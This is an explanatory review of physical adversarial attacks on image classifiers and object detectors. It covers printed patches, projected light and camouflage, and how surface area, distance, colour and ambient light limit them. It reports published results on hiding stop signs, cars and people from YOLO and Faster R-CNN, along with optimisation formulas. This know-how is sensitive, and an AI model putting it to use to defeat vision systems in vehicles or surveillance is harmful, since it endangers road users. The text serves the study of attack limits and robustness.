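# Which objects can be targeted by adversarial patches and projected light: the physical limits

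## What are physical adversarial attacks, and why does the target's surface matter?

A physical adversarial example is a real object or scene that someone has altered so that a vision model makes an error when a camera photographs it. The alteration can be a sticker on a road sign, a printed board that a person carries, or a pattern of light from a projector. Physical attacks grew out of research on adversarial examples in general, which are inputs with small, carefully computed changes that lead a neural network to a wrong answer. Much of that research assumes that the attacker can edit the image file itself. In a physical attack, the attacker can change only what is in front of the camera, so the pattern has to be on a physical surface.

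### What the models output

An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns a probability for each possible label. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and gives each box a class label and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

The detector's output is much larger, and an attacker has to control more of it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLO v2, a detector that divides the picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes per cell, 1,805 in all. For each box, the network gives four coordinates, a probability that the box holds any object, and a probability for each of 80 classes. The program multiplies the object probability by the highest class probability, discards every box whose product falls below a threshold, then removes redundant boxes that overlap heavily.

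An attacker can only change the label a classifier gives, but can make a detector miss an object, mislabel it, or report one that isn't there. To hide an object, the attacker must push the score of every box that would report it below the detection threshold. To mislabel it, the attacker must leave a box in place with the wrong class. Eykholt and colleagues also got YOLO v2 to report nonexistent stop signs by putting stickers on a cupboard and a wall, which worked in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

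Attacks are usually measured by their success rate, the share of images or video frames in which the attack causes the intended error. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) calculates this rate from video by dividing the number of successful frames by the total. The rate counts each frame separately, but a car would probably not act on a single frame. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a real system would generally go by the majority of its predictions.

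### Why digital attacks do not simply carry over

In a typical digital attack, the attacker adds a faint change to every pixel, limited in size so that people do not notice it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the problems with trying this on a road sign. The attacker cannot repaint the background, which also changes with the camera's position. A change too faint for the sensor to register has no effect. Printers reproduce only some colours, and those imperfectly. Distance, angle and lighting also vary from one image to the next.

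So a physical attacker can change only a small region and has to change it strongly. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) likewise reports that physical attacks typically need substantially larger changes than digital ones. Faint changes are even less useful against detectors, which generally resist tiny pixel-level changes better than classifiers do, according to *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026).

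Standard adversarial images often stop working after a minor shift or rotation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) presents a general remedy called expectation over transformation, which optimises a pattern over many simulated views so that it keeps working when angle, distance and brightness change. The Inception-v3 classifier labelled a 3D-printed turtle coloured with this method "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only 2. It labelled a baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso "espresso" in 59 of 100.

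Athalye and colleagues found that an adversarial pattern generally needs a larger change to work across a wider range of views, which makes the attack harder when the target has little surface to put it on.

### The formula, and where the object enters it

Put these constraints together and the result is an optimisation problem that most patch attacks on detectors solve in some variant:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[J\Big(f\big(t\big((1-M)\odot x+M\odot\delta\big)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

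Here $x$ is a picture of the scene with the target in it, and $\delta$ is the pattern. $M$ is the mask, a grid of zeros and ones the same size as the picture, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids pixel by pixel. The expression in the innermost brackets keeps the original picture wherever the mask is 0 and shows the pattern wherever it is 1. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the general form of a patch attack.

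Here $t$ is one simulated view (a rotation, a rescaling, a change of brightness), drawn at random from the collection $T$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the draws, which is called the expectation over transformation. $f$ is the detector, and $J$ reduces its output to one number to minimise. To hide a stop sign, Eykholt and colleagues set $J$ to the highest stop-sign probability of any box in any cell, because once the highest is below the threshold, all the others are too. They also added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and another for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since pixelated patterns lost their effect with distance.

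An attacker with enough computing time can keep improving $\delta$, but the object limits $M$. The mask can hold ones only on the target's usable area, which is the surface that can carry the pattern and that the camera can see. On a sign, the mask can cover the whole face. A hollow object, such as a bicycle or a pair of scissors, has an outline that is mostly gaps, so the mask can cover only thin strips, and much of the detector's box is background.

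The 2018 experiment used two masks on the same kind of stop sign, one covering the full octagon and the other forming two horizontal bars. The researchers optimised both patterns against YOLO v2 and then ran the same videos through another detector, Faster R-CNN.

| Detector | Mask | Sign missed, indoors | Sign missed, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Whole octagon | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Two bars | 85.0% | 63.5% |
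| Faster R-CNN | Whole octagon | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two bars | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Against the model used to optimise the attack, the smaller mask barely reduced success indoors but reduced it by nine points outdoors. Against the unfamiliar detector, it reduced success by more than twenty points in both settings. The bars did especially badly when part of the sign was out of frame, because the pattern could be out of frame too. These results don't establish a general relationship between a pattern's area and its success, since each figure comes from one pattern and fewer than 250 frames, and the two patterns differed in more than size.

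### From prints to projectors

An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to one region and optimised to cause an error. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the first one that worked across arbitrary scenes. The classifier VGG16 labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table, VGG16 changed its label to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

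A sticker placed near a banana made a classifier label the picture as a toaster. This worked because a classifier gives the whole picture one label, and the patch influenced that label more than the fruit did. Brown and colleagues expected a detector, however, to report a toaster only where the patch lay, with its output for the rest of the picture unchanged. If they were right, hiding an object from a detector would require a pattern on the object. A global patch, which sits elsewhere in the scene and suppresses detections without touching the target, would be a counterexample.

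Road signs became the standard target the same year. In 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a small sign classifier, LISA-CNN, classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car. But they had cropped each image to the sign before classifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which have to find the sign in the image first, still recognised such signs, and *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) expressed similar doubts. The YOLO v2 results in the table, published the next year, showed that detectors could be fooled too.

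Those models are all outdated now, and commercial products are a better test. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested the published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic results had suggested.

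A projection attack alters an object's appearance with light from a projector instead of a print. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) shone small coloured squares at toy figures and changed a ResNet38 classifier's output from 89% "automobile" to 57% "truck". In their follow-up, plain white light cut the average probability of "airplane" from 1.000 to 0.151, a randomly placed square cut it to 0.113, and an optimised square cut it to 0.133. Optimisation therefore added almost nothing to the effect of the light. Patch studies have the same problem, so they need a control patch of the same size with no optimised pattern to separate the attack's effect from that of covering the object.

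Later work on projector attacks modelled the physics of projection. *SPAA* (2020) trained a network to predict what the camera would record for a given projected image, and used a mask to exclude pixels that the projector's direct light cannot reach. The usable area is therefore more restricted for a projector than for a print, because the surface must face both the camera and the projector. *Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) likewise included the colour response of the projector and the scene in the optimisation, because uncalibrated patterns failed.

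*SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021) then projected patterns onto stop signs. In a dimmed hall at 120 lux (lumens per square metre, a measure of the light falling on a surface), the patterns hid the sign from four models, including the detectors YOLOv3 and Mask-RCNN, in 97% to 100% of frames, though brighter surroundings cut the rate. Current work mostly tries to make attacks more general. *CAPAA* (2025) uses a single projected pattern designed to work against several classifiers and from several camera poses, since patterns made for one classifier often fail on others. *VIPA* (2026) includes the camera's viewpoint in its formulation of the problem.

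*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists camouflage as another family of attacks, alongside patches and optical attacks. Camouflage wraps or paints a texture over a three-dimensional object. In the formula, it is a print with a very large mask.

### Four quantities on one stop sign

Calling an object "too small" to attack can mean several things. We can distinguish them with simple arithmetic on the stop sign in the SLAP experiments, which measured 60 cm across.

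The stop sign's usable area is its octagonal face, about 0.30 square metres. The coverage ratio is the area of the pattern divided by the visible area of the object, so a square patch 20 cm on a side would cover about 13% of the sign. Some studies, such as the one by Brown and colleagues, divide by the area of the whole image instead, which gives a far smaller ratio for the same patch. Ratios from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same denominator.

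The pixel footprint is the number of image pixels that the pattern occupies at a given distance. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated signs 25 to 90 pixels across. The imagined patch fills 900 pixels on the largest sign but only about 70 on the smallest, which leaves very little room for a pattern, even though the coverage ratio is 13% in both cases. In the 416-by-416-pixel images they used as input for YOLOv3, the patch takes up 0.5% of the picture at the largest sign size and 0.04% at the smallest.

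As the camera moves away, a small object shrinks to too few pixels sooner than a large one. In the 2017 sticker experiments, the researchers photographed a stop sign 76 cm high from as far as 40 feet (12 metres). They photographed a coffee mug 11.2 cm high from no farther than 32 inches (81 cm), citing its size.

A print and a projection that match in area, coverage and footprint can still differ in the colours they can produce. A print can be black or white anywhere on the sign. A projector can only add light to what the surface already reflects, so it cannot turn a dark patch white, as Nichols and Jasper noted. Projectable colours are the colours a projector can make a camera see on a given surface. Lovisotto and colleagues got mostly shades of red on the red part of the stop sign, and more blue tones on the white lettering and border.

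A flat sign does well on all four counts, which may be part of why it has been the test object for so long. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest that objects with little projectable area, such as bikes, are hard targets, and that this drawback applies to every way of making physical adversarial examples, including patches. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) agrees about projectors but gives printed patches a clear advantage on hollow objects. These claims are hard to reconcile, and they leave open whether a shortage of usable surface protects some objects and, if so, whether it protects them from every kind of physical attack.

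## How much of an object must an attack cover, and how large must it appear to the camera?

If having little usable surface protects an object, attacks should get weaker as their patterns get smaller. Several research groups have tested this by resizing a pattern and counting how often the detector fails. Smaller patterns usually caused fewer failures, but the groups measured size in different ways and their results give no common minimum.

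### Why a larger pattern does more

Most of the detectors in this section are convolutional networks. Each unit in the first layer responds to a few adjacent pixels, and each unit in a later layer responds to several adjacent units in the layer before it. Units near the output therefore depend on a large region of the picture, called their receptive field. When a detector scores a box around a car, it combines evidence from the wheels, the windows and the outline. A pattern on the boot replaces only the evidence from the boot, and the remaining evidence still indicates a car.

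A simple approximation shows how this depends on area. For small changes, the detector's score $s$ shifts by roughly

$$\Delta s \approx \sum_{i \in M} w_i\,\delta_i$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels inside the mask $M$, $\delta_i$ is the change at pixel $i$, and $w_i$ measures how strongly the score responds to that pixel. Pixel values have a fixed range. If each one can change by at most $c$, the largest possible drop in the score is $c\sum_{i\in M}|w_i|$, and every pixel added to the mask can only increase it. With equal weights, doubling the area would double the largest drop. Real weights are unequal, so a small pattern on pixels that matter a lot can beat a large one on pixels that matter little. Patches make large changes, for which the approximation is poor, so it's a guide to the direction of the effect and not to its size.

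Success rates should also level off as patterns grow, because once the detector's score is below the detection threshold in nearly every frame, extra area can add few more successes.

A pattern can affect a detector's output well beyond its own edges, so it need not cover every part of an object to affect the whole detection. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) digitally added two patterns to a picture of a car and mapped YOLOv2's output cell by cell. Patterns optimised to lower the probability that a box holds any object lowered it across the whole grid, and YOLOv2 detected nothing. Patterns optimised against the label "car" did not change that probability, and YOLOv2 still drew a box around the car but labelled it a person. These results come from a single picture.

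### Size tests on photographs and cars

In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) inserted square patterns into photographs of 416 by 416 pixels to try to stop YOLOv3 from detecting anything. The patterns ranged from 20 to 140 pixels on a side, in steps of 20. Patterns smaller than 60 by 60 pixels, about 2% of the image, never exceeded a 50% success rate. At 100 by 100 pixels, or 5.78% of the image, the success rate passed 90%, and larger patterns added little.

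They measured success against a control patch, a plain white square of the same size in the same place. For each photograph, they counted the objects YOLOv3 found with the adversarial pattern and with the white square. If it found ten with the white square and three with the pattern, success was 70%. The success rate therefore doesn't count objects that YOLOv3 missed only because the patch covered them.

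The sweep used only eight photographs, though, and its percentages are shares of the image. The patterns did not have to be on the objects (a later section covers this type of attack), so the 5.78% figure does not directly measure how much of a car or a sign an attacker would need to cover.

The same researchers then kept the size at 100 by 100 pixels and varied the training, testing on 5,000 photographs. Success depended heavily on how they had optimised the pattern and where they put it. A pattern optimised in the centre of the picture had a 95% success rate there, but moving it by as little as one pixel reduced this to about 18%. Patterns optimised at random positions reached 73.5% wherever they were placed. Printed patterns did worse. The first ones failed to push any object below the detection threshold, and those retrained with simulated changes of colour, brightness, rotation and size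 averaged 56.1%.

Hoory and colleagues measured how much of the object itself a pattern must cover. They filmed a car with a flat screen on its rear, from up to 60 degrees to either side, and digitally inserted patterns of different sizes into the frames. A pattern covering 15% of the car's rear stopped YOLOv2 from reporting a car in more than 90% of frames. Smaller patterns did much worse and larger ones only slightly better, a levelling off that Pavlitskaya and colleagues also saw. From an angle, the camera also sees the side of the car, so the pattern covers a smaller share of the visible car than of the rear.

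Success rates fell when the attack used real screens in an underground car park. One screen on the rear worked in 43.4% of frames at best, and adding a second on the car's left side raised this to 74%. The second screen added area but also made a pattern visible from the side, so area alone can't explain the increase. Hoory and colleagues counted any frame without the label "car" as a success, including frames where YOLOv2 reported a bus or a truck.

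The larger a patch is, the more important it is to compare it with a control patch, because a large enough patch of anything will hide objects. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared optimised patterns with random ones at 160 by 160 and 320 by 320 pixels. It reported mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or detects ones that aren't there.

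| Faster R-CNN trained on | No patch | Random, 160 px | Optimised, 160 px | Random, 320 px | Optimised, 320 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs of cars | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Drone photographs of one vehicle type | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

Patch size affected the score, and optimisation mattered at both sizes. On the aerial photographs, the large random patch alone removed two fifths of the score, so the optimised pattern was not responsible for the whole fall from 0.45 to 0.00. On the drone photographs, the random patches did not lower the score.

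### Area against optimisation on shirts

Niederhut's *Area is all you need* (2023) argued that published attacks had become more successful mainly because they had grown bigger. In the earlier results he collected, for instance, one group's whole-shirt print hid people from YOLOv2 about 50% of the time and from YOLOv3 about 0% of the time. The same group's large poster hid them about 70% and 40% of the time, respectively.

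To test the idea, he optimised two patterns against YOLOv2, one filling 30% of the box around a person during optimisation and the other 20%. He printed each pattern at two sizes on shirts, and one person wore them 2 metres from a camera while turning slightly from side to side. Each shirt gave about 200 frames.

| Size during optimisation | Printed at 35 × 25 cm | Printed at 25 × 19 cm |
|---|---|---|
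| 30% of the person's box | 43% success | 22% success |
| 20% of the person's box | 0% success | 2% success |

A shirt with the control patch, a checkerboard, scored 0%. Cutting the first pattern's printed area roughly in half also cut its success in half. Niederhut concluded that total area is the larger factor in how well a patch works.

Niederhut's table doesn't really support this. The two large prints had the same area, but one hid its wearer in 43% of frames and the other in none. Changing the pattern made more difference than changing the size of the print. He suggests that a very small patch may leave too little room for the optimisation to find an effective pattern. If he is right, area matters both when the researcher computes the pattern and when the camera photographs it.

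The shirts that failed still had some effect. The detector's average confidence was 0.83 for the checkerboard, and 0.70 and 0.64 for the two prints of the weaker pattern. These scores were all above the detection threshold of 0.40, and a success rate does not measure changes in confidence above the threshold.

His next experiment is better evidence that area matters. He optimised a small element that repeats across a whole shirt, which hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 89% of frames and lowered average confidence to 0.05. But he had optimised the element to repeat, so area was again not the only thing that changed. Even with this coverage, the shirt's success rate was 0% against both YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN.

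Niederhut also printed three clothing patterns from other papers, two of them extended over most of a shirt. All three scored 0% on all three detectors. He had copied them from screenshots, which may have lost detail, so this is weak evidence against the original papers. But it does show that a pattern that doesn't work performs about as well as a checkerboard, even when it covers most of a shirt.

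### The same pattern in another place or shape

In *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch*, Shapira, Bitton and colleagues (2022) optimised a pattern for car bonnets to make YOLOv5s, a small detector released in 2020, label cars in surveillance video as buses. They printed the pattern for two toy cars, then filmed about 80 frames for each change to its position or proportions.

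| Pattern on the toy car | Label switched to "bus" | Reported as both car and bus |
|---|---|---|
| On the bonnet, original shape | 95.9% | 7.5% |
| On the door | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| On the boot | 83.0% | 20.8% |
| Stretched into a wide rectangle | 93.6% | 21.8% |
| Narrowed into a slim rectangle | 72.6% | 15.3% |
| Random pattern, same size as the original | 3.7% | 0% |

The random pattern rules out covering as the explanation. Moving the pattern lowered the attack's success rate by at most 13 percentage points, while narrowing it lowered the rate by 23. The narrow version presumably had a smaller area as well as different proportions, and the test can't show which change caused the drop. The last column also weakens the door result. In a third of cases YOLOv5s reported a car as well as a bus, so a traffic system using it would still have received a correct report.

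The way the researchers simulated the car made a similar difference. Shapira and colleagues optimised another pattern with an older method, which pastes the pattern into the middle of the car's bounding box instead of fitting it to the bonnet. This pattern reached only 68.6% on the toy cars' bonnets.

### Four objects and their coverage ratios

If coverage decided the outcome, it should also explain why some objects are harder to attack than others. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* allows a rough check, because it reports attacks on a cup, a stop sign, a small car and a potted plant, along with the sizes of the objects and the patches. Some patches were optimised on a computer in the usual way and then printed. The others came from PAPLA, a method that optimises a pattern by projecting it onto the object, photographing the result, adjusting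 the pattern and repeating.

A 10 cm square patch on a stop sign 30 cm across gives a coverage ratio of 100/900, or 11%. With no patch, YOLOv3 scored all four objects at around 1.0.

| Object | Object size | Patch size | Coverage ratio | YOLOv3 score, printed patch | YOLOv3 score, projected patch | Faster R-CNN score lost to projected patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 10 × 11 cm | 4 × 4 cm | 15% | 0.65 | 0.15 | 100% |
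| Stop sign | 30 × 30 cm | 10 × 10 cm | 11% | 1.00 | 0 | 14.9% |
| Car | 33 × 11 cm | 4.5 × 4.5 cm | 6% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 100% |
| Plant | 34 × 20 cm | 4 × 4 cm | 2% | 0.86 | 0.26 | 41.6% |

These ratios are a little low because they treat each object as a full rectangle. The sign's octagonal face fills about 83% of its square, so its true ratio is nearer 13%. A plant also fills less than its full rectangle because there are gaps between its leaves.

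With printed patches, the cup had the highest coverage ratio and its score fell the most, but the other objects did not follow this pattern. The sign's score did not fall with 11% coverage, while the plant's fell slightly with 2%. The projected patches came closer to the expected order on YOLOv3, since the plant had the least coverage and kept the highest score. But the car's and the cup's scores ended up level, although the cup's coverage ratio was two and a half times the car's.

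The order is completely different in the last column, which shows results for another attack, one that restricts patterns to natural-looking images, against Faster R-CNN. The detector no longer found the car or the cup, but the stop sign, which YOLOv3 had missed completely, kept about 85% of its score. The sign and the size of the patch were the same in both tests.

The order changes again with a newer detector. When the researchers tested the patterns made for YOLOv3 on YOLO11, a 2024 model, the scores for the plant and the cup fell to zero and the score for the stop sign fell by 31.4%. YOLO11 did not detect the toy car even without a patch, which suggests that it already had trouble recognising some of these objects. YOLOv3 was also less certain about the plant, giving it a score of 0.81 without a patch in a separate test at half a metre, compared with at least 0.97 for everything else.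 An object that a detector barely recognises takes less disturbance to hide, whatever its area.

The gap between the printed and projected columns is much larger than the differences between objects. Nominal coverage can't explain it, since the researchers kept the patch sizes the same, but they optimised the printed and projected patches differently. Pictures with projected patches also differed from the clean pictures about four times as much as pictures with printed ones did, which the researchers suggest was partly because light spread into the surrounding scene. If so, the projections covered more than the table shows. Separating the effect of the pattern from that of the extra light would require a control projection with no optimised pattern.

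Four objects are too few to fit a curve to. The camera distance also varied, from 0.5 metres for the cup and 0.6 for the plant to 1.5 for the sign and the car, so the patches differed in how many pixels they occupied as well as in how much of each object they covered.

### How distance turns area into pixels

The pinhole camera is the standard simple model of how large an object appears in a picture. Light from the object passes in straight lines through a tiny hole and lands on a sensor behind it. The object and its image form two similar triangles that meet at the hole, which gives

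$$w = \frac{f\,W}{Z}$$

Here $W$ is the object's real width, $Z$ is its distance from the camera, and $w$ is its width in pixels. The focal length $f$ is the distance from the pinhole to the sensor, also in pixels.

This example uses a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a picture 1,280 pixels wide, which gives a field of view of about 65 degrees. The camera faces the 60 cm stop sign from the previous section, with its imagined 20 cm patch.

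| Distance | Width of sign | Width of patch | Pixels in patch | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 120 px | 40 px | 1,600 | 13% |
| 10 m | 60 px | 20 px | 400 | 13% |
| 20 m | 30 px | 10 px | 100 | 13% |
| 40 m | 15 px | 5 px | 25 | 13% |

Each time the distance doubles, the object and the patch take up a quarter as many pixels, but the patch still covers the same fraction of the object. Many detectors also shrink the image before processing it. In an image shrunk to 416 pixels across, the patch in this example is only 6.5 pixels wide at 10 metres.

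The pattern loses fine detail first. Each camera pixel records the average light from a small area of the patch, which is 2 cm across at 20 metres in this example. Stripes or dots finer than this blend into one colour, so the detector receives a different pattern from the one the attacker computed. Eykholt and colleagues guard against this by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

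By the same formula, a pattern from the photograph sweep that is 100 pixels wide in a 416-pixel picture would have to be about 3 metres across if it were 10 metres from this camera. Pavlitskaya and colleagues note that larger patches must be either close to the camera or physically very large.

By the same formula, with a 1,000-pixel focal length, the four patches in the PAPLA comparison would be 80 pixels wide on the cup, 67 on both the sign and the plant, and 30 on the car. Despite the equal widths, the projected patch took the sign to 0 on YOLOv3 and left the plant at 0.26. The car's patch was by far the narrowest but did about as well as the cup's. Like coverage, width in pixels doesn't predict how the four objects rank by attack success.

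For a single pattern, however, losing pixels reduces success. Niederhut shrank the frames of his whole-shirt pattern before passing them to YOLOv2. Success fell from 89% to 79% at half the original width and height, and to 7% at a quarter. The person shrank along with the shirt, so the pattern covered the same share of the person. Heavy image compression, which removes fine detail but keeps the number of pixels, still left success at 74%. He adds that the resizing software may account for part of the effect.

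Cao, Zhang and colleagues report the same difficulty with driving data in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025). They found that patterns trained on images around 600 pixels wide do poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, in which pedestrians fill a smaller part of the scene. To address this, they placed about half of the training images inside a blank frame of 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, which keeps each person's size in pixels but makes the person a smaller part of the image.

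In tests on seven driving datasets, the change in training scale and a new optimisation objective together raised the average success rate from 35.9% to 47.7% for patterns optimised on YOLOv2, and from 45.2% to 51.8% for those optimised on YOLOv5. These figures don't show how much the training scale contributed on its own.

Cao and colleagues also defined success more strictly. Older measures can count a pedestrian as missed even when the detector has drawn several partial boxes around them, and a car would brake for those boxes. The new rate counts a picture as a success only if at least one pedestrian has no box touching them. Success rates from earlier size tests on people may therefore be too high.

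### A patch that failed in every frame

The longest-range test in this group also failed most completely. Hartnett and colleagues printed their patterns on paper up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square and filmed a Jeep from a drone at a desert property in California, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres) up. They fixed patches to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. The patches were meant to produce false detections and suppress real ones nearby, but the researchers found no frame in 22 videos in which this happened.

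Too little coverage does not seem to have been the problem. Going by typical car dimensions, a 1.2-metre square covers roughly 17% to 20% of a car viewed from above by a drone, and 15% was enough in Hoory and colleagues' digital test.

The researchers photographed the prints close up with a phone and gave the pictures to the detectors. The patterns produced many false detections, so printing had not ruined them. The patterns also worked when the researchers inserted them digitally into the desert footage, which ruled out the scenery and left lighting and scale as the remaining explanations for the failure.

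The satellite pictures used for one of the patterns show 30 cm of ground per pixel, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres on a side. The printed patch was 40 times smaller. From 400 feet, the camera in the worked example would show it about 10 pixels wide.

Hartnett and colleagues then tried much smaller changes of scale on a computer. Shrinking only the pattern to 89.5% of its size completely eliminated the pattern's effect, and so did shrinking only the picture.

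Lost pixels are unlikely to explain that result, because reducing a pattern to 89.5% of its width and height still leaves 80% of its pixels. Niederhut's shirt pattern lost 75% of its pixels when he halved the width and height of the frames, and its success rate dropped by only ten points. The overhead patterns seem to have depended on appearing at exactly the size used in training, much as the fixed patterns of Pavlitskaya and colleagues depended on their exact position. The drone footage also suggests this, because the patches failed even in shots where the drone had descended close to the Jeep.

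Distance can therefore defeat a pattern by leaving too few pixels to carry it, or by showing it at a size it wasn't optimised for. An attacker can address the second problem by training over many sizes, which is part of expectation over transformation. Hartnett and colleagues randomly resized only one of their patterns, between half and double size, and it made no noticeable difference, but that range is small compared with a factor of 40.

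They also acknowledge that they tried only one attack method, used modestly trained detectors that didn't closely match the desert scenes, and judged some results by eye. The failure is good evidence that these patterns stopped working when the scale changed, but it doesn't show that no patch can work from the air.

### Why a projected patch did better from farther away

PAPLA found that its projected patch worked better when it covered fewer pixels in the image, although losing pixels would be expected to weaken it. It tested a 4.5 cm patch on the 33 cm car in every combination of three camera distances, three angles, three projectors and three levels of room light, for a total of 81 runs. It measured the percentage by which the patch reduced YOLOv3's confidence. The pixel widths below again assume the camera from the worked example.

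| Camera distance | Width of patch | Coverage ratio | Median confidence reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 90 px | 6% | 0.65% |
| 1 m | 45 px | 6% | 15.91% |
| 1.5 m | 30 px | 6% | 76.53% |

The patch was almost useless at the nearest position and highly effective at the farthest, where it covered one ninth as many pixels. Distance had a far stronger statistical effect than any other factor in the experiment.

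Beyond 1.5 metres, the limit of the tested range, YOLOv3 failed to detect the car with or without a patch. So at 1.5 metres the detector was already close to failing to detect it, even without a patch. The patch had weakened with distance, but the margin it had to overcome had probably shrunk faster.

The way detectors compute confidence makes this more plausible. YOLOv3 first produces an unbounded number $z$ and then converts it into a probability:

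$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This curve is nearly flat at the top. In an invented example, a nearby car gives $z = 9$ and a patch lowers it by 5.5, so the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.97, a reduction of 3%. A more distant car gives $z = 4$, and the patch, with fewer pixels, lowers it by only 5. The probability then falls from 0.98 to 0.27, a reduction of 73%, even though the patch changed $z$ by less. In the four-object comparison, YOLOv3 still gave a clean car of the same size a score of around 1.0 at 1.5 metres, but the score can stay that high after $z$ has fallen a long way.

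This account is an inference from where detection stopped. Comparing $z$ for the car without a patch at each distance would test it.

PAPLA's result is consistent with the desert failure if we account for the differences in training. PAPLA optimised a new pattern in front of the camera for each run, so the pattern always suited the test distance. The overhead patterns had to work at sizes far from those in their training data. The ranges also differed greatly. A real car is about 13 times as long as the model, so the model at 0.5 to 1.5 metres fills about as many pixels as a real car at roughly 6 to 20 metres, which is much closer than the drone's 122 metres.

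The model car may also exaggerate the effect. At 1.5 metres, it would still be 220 pixels wide on the example camera, which is not small. YOLOv3 may have performed poorly because the object was a toy in a laboratory. If so, the margin on a real car would last to a much greater distance.

Where the margin does shrink this way, an attack can fail both up close, because the detector's confidence is too high to overcome, and far away, because the camera can't resolve the pattern or the detector would miss the object even without the attack. Success at long range may not matter much for a vehicle driving towards a stop sign, because the sign fills more pixels as the vehicle approaches and the detector gets more chances to find it.

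## How do light, colour and material limit a projection?

Projection can be nearly ineffective even on a surface that is large enough and close enough to the camera. A projector adds light to a surface rather than replacing its colour as a print does, so what the camera records also depends on the surface's own colour, the ambient light and how the material reflects. Researchers have measured the effects of ambient light and surface colour, but work on gloss, glass and reflective sign material is mostly theoretical.

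### Adding light instead of replacing colour

Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe one point in the camera's picture as

$$g = Vz + b$$

Here $z$ is the red, green and blue light that the projector sends to that point. $V$ is a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how the surface reflects each colour and how the camera registers it. Background light contributes $b$, which the projector cannot reduce, so the point cannot look darker than $b$.

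A simpler version is enough for rough arithmetic:

$$g = \rho\,(A + L), \qquad 0 \le L \le L_{\max}$$

A surface reflects a fraction $\rho$ of the ambient light $A$ and projected light $L$ that hit it. A print changes $\rho$, while a projector changes $L$.

Suppose black ink reflects 5% of the light and white paper 80%. The white areas of a print are then 16 times as bright as the black ones, whether in a dim hall or in full sun, because the same $A$ multiplies both reflectances. A projected pattern has no such fixed ratio, because the ambient light determines how bright its dark areas are.

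### The SLAP colour model

For SLAP, the stop-sign attack introduced earlier, Lovisotto and colleagues measured the effects of these factors together instead of calculating each one. They shone 27 colours on the sign, one after another, and filmed the results. For each colour on the plain sign, they averaged what the camera recorded under each projected colour. Each measurement joined three colours: the surface colour $c_s$, the projected colour $c_p$ and the colour the camera saw, $c_o$. They then fitted a small neural network $\mathcal{P}$ to predict the third from the other two:

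$$\mathcal{P}(c_s, c_p) \approx c_o$$

The optimisation can run through this network. Each step predicts how the sign will look to the camera under the current projection, passes the predicted image to the detector and adjusts the projection. The result uses only colours that can be projected.

The model has no separate terms for ambient light, projector strength, camera exposure or material because the measured samples already include their effects. It is accurate for one set of conditions, with predicted colours off by less than 1% per channel, but a change in conditions can require new samples. Lovisotto and colleagues fitted a new model for each light level they tested indoors. They sampled the colours with one camera and tested the attack with another, so the measurements carried over between at least those two cameras.

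### Why a red sign stays red

Red paint looks red because it absorbs most green and blue light. Shining more green or blue on it therefore changes little. In an example with invented fractions, the red face of a sign reflects 60% of red light and 5% of green and blue, and the white lettering reflects 80% of all three. Each colour channel receives 120 units of ambient light and up to 800 from the projector.

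| Part of the sign | Red reaching the camera | Green reaching the camera | Blue reaching the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red face | 72 to 552 | 6 to 46 | 6 to 46 |
| White lettering | 96 to 736 | 96 to 736 | 96 to 736 |

On the red face, the projector can produce at most 46 units of green, less than the 72 units of red that the ambient light supplies alone. Every projection leaves the face redder than it is green or blue, but the lettering can take on almost any tint. This matches the colours that Lovisotto and colleagues measured on their real sign.

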